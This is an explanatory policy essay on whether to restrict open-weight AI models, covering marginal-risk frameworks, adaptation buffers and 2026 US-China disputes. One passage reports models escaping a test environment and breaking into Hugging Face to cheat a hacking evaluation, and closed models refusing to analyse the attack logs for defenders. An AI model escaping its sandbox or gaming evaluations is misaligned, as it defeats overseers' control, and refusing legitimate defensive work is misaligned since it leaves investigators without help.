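Suppose that publishing a model's weights raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000, and that the pandemic would kill 10 million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, although nobody would notice such a small increase in risk until the pandemic happened. The benefit to weigh against those deaths is only what people gain from having the weights themselves, since most of them could do the same work with a closed model. Caution also has the advantage that a government can later allow a release it has blocked.

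The usual objection to restricting access is that the restriction wouldn't last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 for at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that had started restricting such models in 2020 would have had to supervise all of them by then, and many more since.

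This pattern is why Toner warned that controls would grow more invasive and less effective. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but it began rescinding the rule that May. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that open-weight models have since passed the level of ability that regulators were trying to restrict.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the kind of government power involved. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June shutdown of Fable 5 seems to meet all three criteria. They prefer the outcome of a 1995 dispute over bomb-making instructions on the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced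 a bill that would first have outlawed all distribution of the instructions. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

That solution works poorly for model weights, because a developer who publishes them rarely knows who will misuse them. The objection about cost is stronger, but it applies more to the next twenty years than to the next two. Only a handful of companies now publish the weights of models close to the frontier, and the strongest have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. If those companies stopped, the capability lag would lengthen almost at once. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites reports from July that Beijing was considering export controls on such models, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

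### What does a release add?

Supporters of open release point out that attackers already have search engines, older models and free hacking tools. Kapoor and Bommasani proposed six steps for assessing how much risk open models add beyond these, and applied the steps to the example of finding software flaws. The table's second column summarises their answers from February 2024, and the third adds later evidence.

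| Step | Answer in February 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find flaws | Models can also exploit many of the flaws |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Already serious, since tools for finding flaws were free | Higher, because criminals also use closed models |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same tools in defenders' hands | Large companies also search their software with frontier models |
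| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | In a test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | Fairly easily, since they have better access to their own systems | Still true of browsers, much less so of systems that owners rarely update |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep getting better tools and will use them | They have the tools, but many are slow to install fixes |

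In 2024 Kapoor and Bommasani judged the marginal risk to be low. That judgment is harder to make now, at least for hospitals and other organizations that are slow to patch their software, because the evidence at the framework's fourth step and the assumption at its sixth have both weakened. The framework is useful partly because it shows which answers changed.

Evidence about marginal risk doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and Bommasani found a considerable marginal risk from open models that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users could adapt these models to a particular victim, and many of the models ran on a phone. Even so, Kapoor and Bommasani thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and recommended acting against the adapted versions and the sites that distribute the images.

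They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though that didn't make the studies wrong.

### What people gain from open weights

Research is one of the clearer benefits of releasing a model's weights. Scientists need the weights to study the model's internal workings, and anyone repeating an old experiment needs the same model, which the company may have withdrawn. For some questions, such as where a model picked up a bias, researchers usually also need the training data, which most developers keep private.

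Open models can also help defenders when closed ones refuse. According to Uren, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping a test environment to cheat on a hacking evaluation. Closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to another company. Vetted access to a closed model could partly solve this problem, but Anthropic takes about two days to approve even its lowest tier, so a company would have to apply before a break-in.

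The economic argument for open models is that a start-up can adapt a published model instead of paying to train its own. Kapoor and Bommasani estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices. But they doubt that open models would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

Open weights also give countries other than the United States and China some independence. In June the American government cut off every foreign customer of Fable 5 in an evening, which it couldn't have done if the model had already been on the customers' own servers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" in which middle powers would combine open models with varied hardware and pool their buying power. Sharma (2026) warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that free Chinese models can create a new dependence, because Chinese companies give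 away the weights and sell the services around them. This dependence is milder, since a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides, but its users may still rely on China for updates and support.

Some people fear concentrated power at least as much as terrorism. Kapoor and Bommasani note that a closed developer alone decides what its model may do for all its users. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, technology companies and industry groups argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter has 32 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

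Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position, since chipmakers benefit from having more models, while closed developers make money by selling access. These financial interests don't make either side wrong. Open weights are only a partial check on concentrated power, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a university with eight.

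### The trouble with measuring one release at a time

The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after publishing them, but argue that defenders need comparable models. This argument is stronger for software than for biology.

Small marginal risks add up over many releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. A regulator could detect this buildup by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

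Kapoor and Bommasani also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A low score is therefore not enough to justify publishing a model that can't be withdrawn afterwards.

### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

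For hacking, she suggests teaching critical infrastructure operators about the coming threats, building the newest AI abilities into common defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests having companies that make DNA on request screen both the sequence and the customer. She also suggests vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

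Toner thinks developers could lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier abilities private for a while, which she supports, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial of that year's models found only a small and uncertain benefit for novices, so there may have been more time than she feared.

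Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation adaptation: reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They sort the measures by when they take effect:

- **Avoidance** makes people less likely to attempt the harmful act. Against terrorists who hack infrastructure, this could mean international agreements on tracking and prosecuting them.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws first.
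- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attack. Hospitals can keep backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the electricity grid.

These measures address the share who try, the chance of success and the damage, which are the terms in the earlier risk formula that access controls don't change. Many would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and stockpiles and disease monitoring would help in a natural pandemic. Money spent on them is therefore less likely to be wasted if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

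Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They warn that AI may move faster than the cycle, and note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the internet as an example. When worms began spreading through networks and causing billions of dollars in damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Instead, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, paid people to report flaws and got better at issuing fixes. The transition was painful, and for a time teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

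Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for how little governments do to prepare. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that created the risk, which many people find satisfying. This explanation is plausible, but it somewhat weakens their case for preparation, which depends on competent government. The political obstacles that have kept governments from doing more may also make preparation fail.

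### Months of warning and years of work

The obvious difficulty is that the buffer may last only months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that Mythos Preview was a fairly easy case. Companies such as Mozilla could use it privately to find and patch flaws in their own products, so a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take much longer. Past experience supports the distinction:

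| Defence | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Patching well-maintained software | Perhaps a few weeks |
| Patching neglected systems | Often more than six months, since nearly half of the flaws attackers were exploiting in mid-2026 dated from before that year |
| Monitoring American sewage for Covid-19 | About eight months from the first American case to a national system |
| Producing a Covid-19 vaccine | About eleven months from the genetic sequence to the first major Western authorisation |
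| Screening DNA orders in the United States | Voluntary guidance in 2010, with the government still revising its rules in 2025 |

The vaccine figure makes development look faster than it was, because scientists had already worked for years on related viruses and on the method of making the vaccine. It also leaves out the time needed to produce and distribute billions of doses. Screening was slow because governments were reluctant to make it compulsory, even though the technology existed, so political will could shorten that delay more than any new invention.

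A rough calculation compares lengthening the buffer with finishing the defences sooner. Suppose that the buffer lasts six months, the defences take three years to build, and one attack succeeds every two years on average after the buffer ends and before the defences are complete. That leaves 30 months of exposure and an average of 1.25 successful attacks. Doubling the buffer to a year reduces this average to 1. With the original six-month buffer, building the defences in half the time reduces it to 0.5, and starting them a year earlier reduces it to 0.75.

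Delaying access by a month helps as much as finishing the defences a month sooner. But a three-year defence programme can be shortened by many more months than access can be delayed when competitors will soon match the model. In biology, the most practical option may be to prepare early, since governments can build stockpiles and monitoring systems before anyone trains a dangerous model.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might be unable to change in time. She argues that preparation is the best available use of effort, but doesn't claim it is sure to work.

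### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has treated open models mainly as a problem of non-state actors. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious groups could obtain AI and examine whether existing arms-control frameworks could help. Lopez Conte warned in UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) that the risk was growing and that policy hadn't kept up.

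The debate in Washington has mostly been about China and money. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of copying American models by distillation and threatened sanctions. Uren reports that they also raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October the government had done neither and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

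In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and then took years to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the companies the report examined. The committees want the United States to build its own competitive open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

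These measures may reduce Chinese influence, but they would do little about terrorists and criminals. A gang could still download a Chinese model that a purchasing ban stops government offices from using. An American programme of open models could even give attackers more models to choose from, unless the developers filter the training data or test the models carefully before release.

Businesses mostly oppose broad restrictions. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance (BSA) cited lower costs across many industries as a reason to preserve that access. BSA doesn't oppose every restriction, and in July it had asked Congress for narrowly tailored safeguards on frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues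 that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. An August article in Just Security, an online journal on law and policy, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China.

It is also unclear what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement one, questions that Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) raise in *Where the Weight Lies*. A ban could bind American developers, cloud companies and download sites, which would inconvenience a casual user, but it would hardly affect someone who already had the model or could get it from a foreign site. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

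Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if a frightening open model appears before the government has a policy, the security agencies could easily persuade political leaders that a crackdown is the only choice. Officials couldn't rely on the model's safeguards, since users can remove them, and they would have no agreed tests. A developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its own model might also hesitate to tell a government that had reacted so abruptly in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI to develop tests now that assume the safeguards will fail. Their proposal is useful to both camps, because a government needs such tests to justify a restriction as well as to permit a release.

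### Can the United States and China work together?

American companies build most of the strongest closed models and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open ones, so neither government can do much alone to lengthen the buffer. In the Brookings collection of January 2026, which grew out of a dialogue with Tsinghua University, Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines for cyber, chemical and biological uses. Without them, attackers can choose whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two governments to share information about attackers and set up a hotline for cases such as a terrorist group disguising its attack as the other country's work.

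The United States and China have agreed on little about AI so far. Zheng Lefeng writes that their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng considers this agreement largely symbolic, but still evidence that rivals can agree about unacceptable risks. He thinks bilateral cooperation is necessary but far from sufficient, and wants to extend it through the United Nations.

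Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar, is more doubtful. Laboratories and computers aren't as large or distinctive as nuclear plants, and he expects controls to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. The threat of sanctions over distillation, six months after the essays appeared, suggests he had reason for doubt. But sharing the name of a suspected bomber is much easier than agreeing on which models a company may publish, so the modest proposals could survive a hostile relationship.

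Qi Haotian also considers poorer countries, many of which are more exposed to cybercrime and disinformation and less able to police them, so a small group can cause disproportionate disruption. Restrictions designed by the two leading powers could also deny these countries useful technology and widen the gap with rich countries. Qi wants them to receive help with regulation and technical capacity rather than be excluded. The Atlantic Council reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries such help in July, a day after 29 countries founded a new AI organisation based in Shanghai.

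Qi's concern is a reason for caution about open release too. Nigeria gains from free models, but it also has to fight Boko Haram, and publishing a more capable model does not by itself protect a Nigerian hospital or power station. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that Europe needs to invest in safety and preparedness at the same time if it is to gain the independence that open models could bring.

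### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the dispute is about what "nonproliferation" means. Toner finds that many people who call for it want a delay of a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists. Their view is close to hers. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, explicitly want lasting controls against misuse.

The remaining disagreements are largely about facts. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions will give defenders a few months at most, which would justify putting nearly all effort into preparation. If open models need thirteen months to match a model like Mythos Preview, as one extrapolation suggested, defenders would have time for much more than urgent patches.

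The faster AI progresses, the less defenders can do with each month of delay. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months reported by METR, the length of task an agent can finish more than triples in half a year. Defenders could spend a six-month buffer preparing for one model, only for attackers to get a far more capable one soon after. Fast progress also makes it more likely that several new threats will arrive at once, and Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if that happens.

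People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of software, while supporters of restriction draw on biology. Each side could be right about its own example, which would favour publishing models that are good at programming and holding back those with expert skills in virology. A general-purpose model usually has both, so this policy would depend on whether developers can leave out the biology, which the filtering experiments suggest is partly possible.
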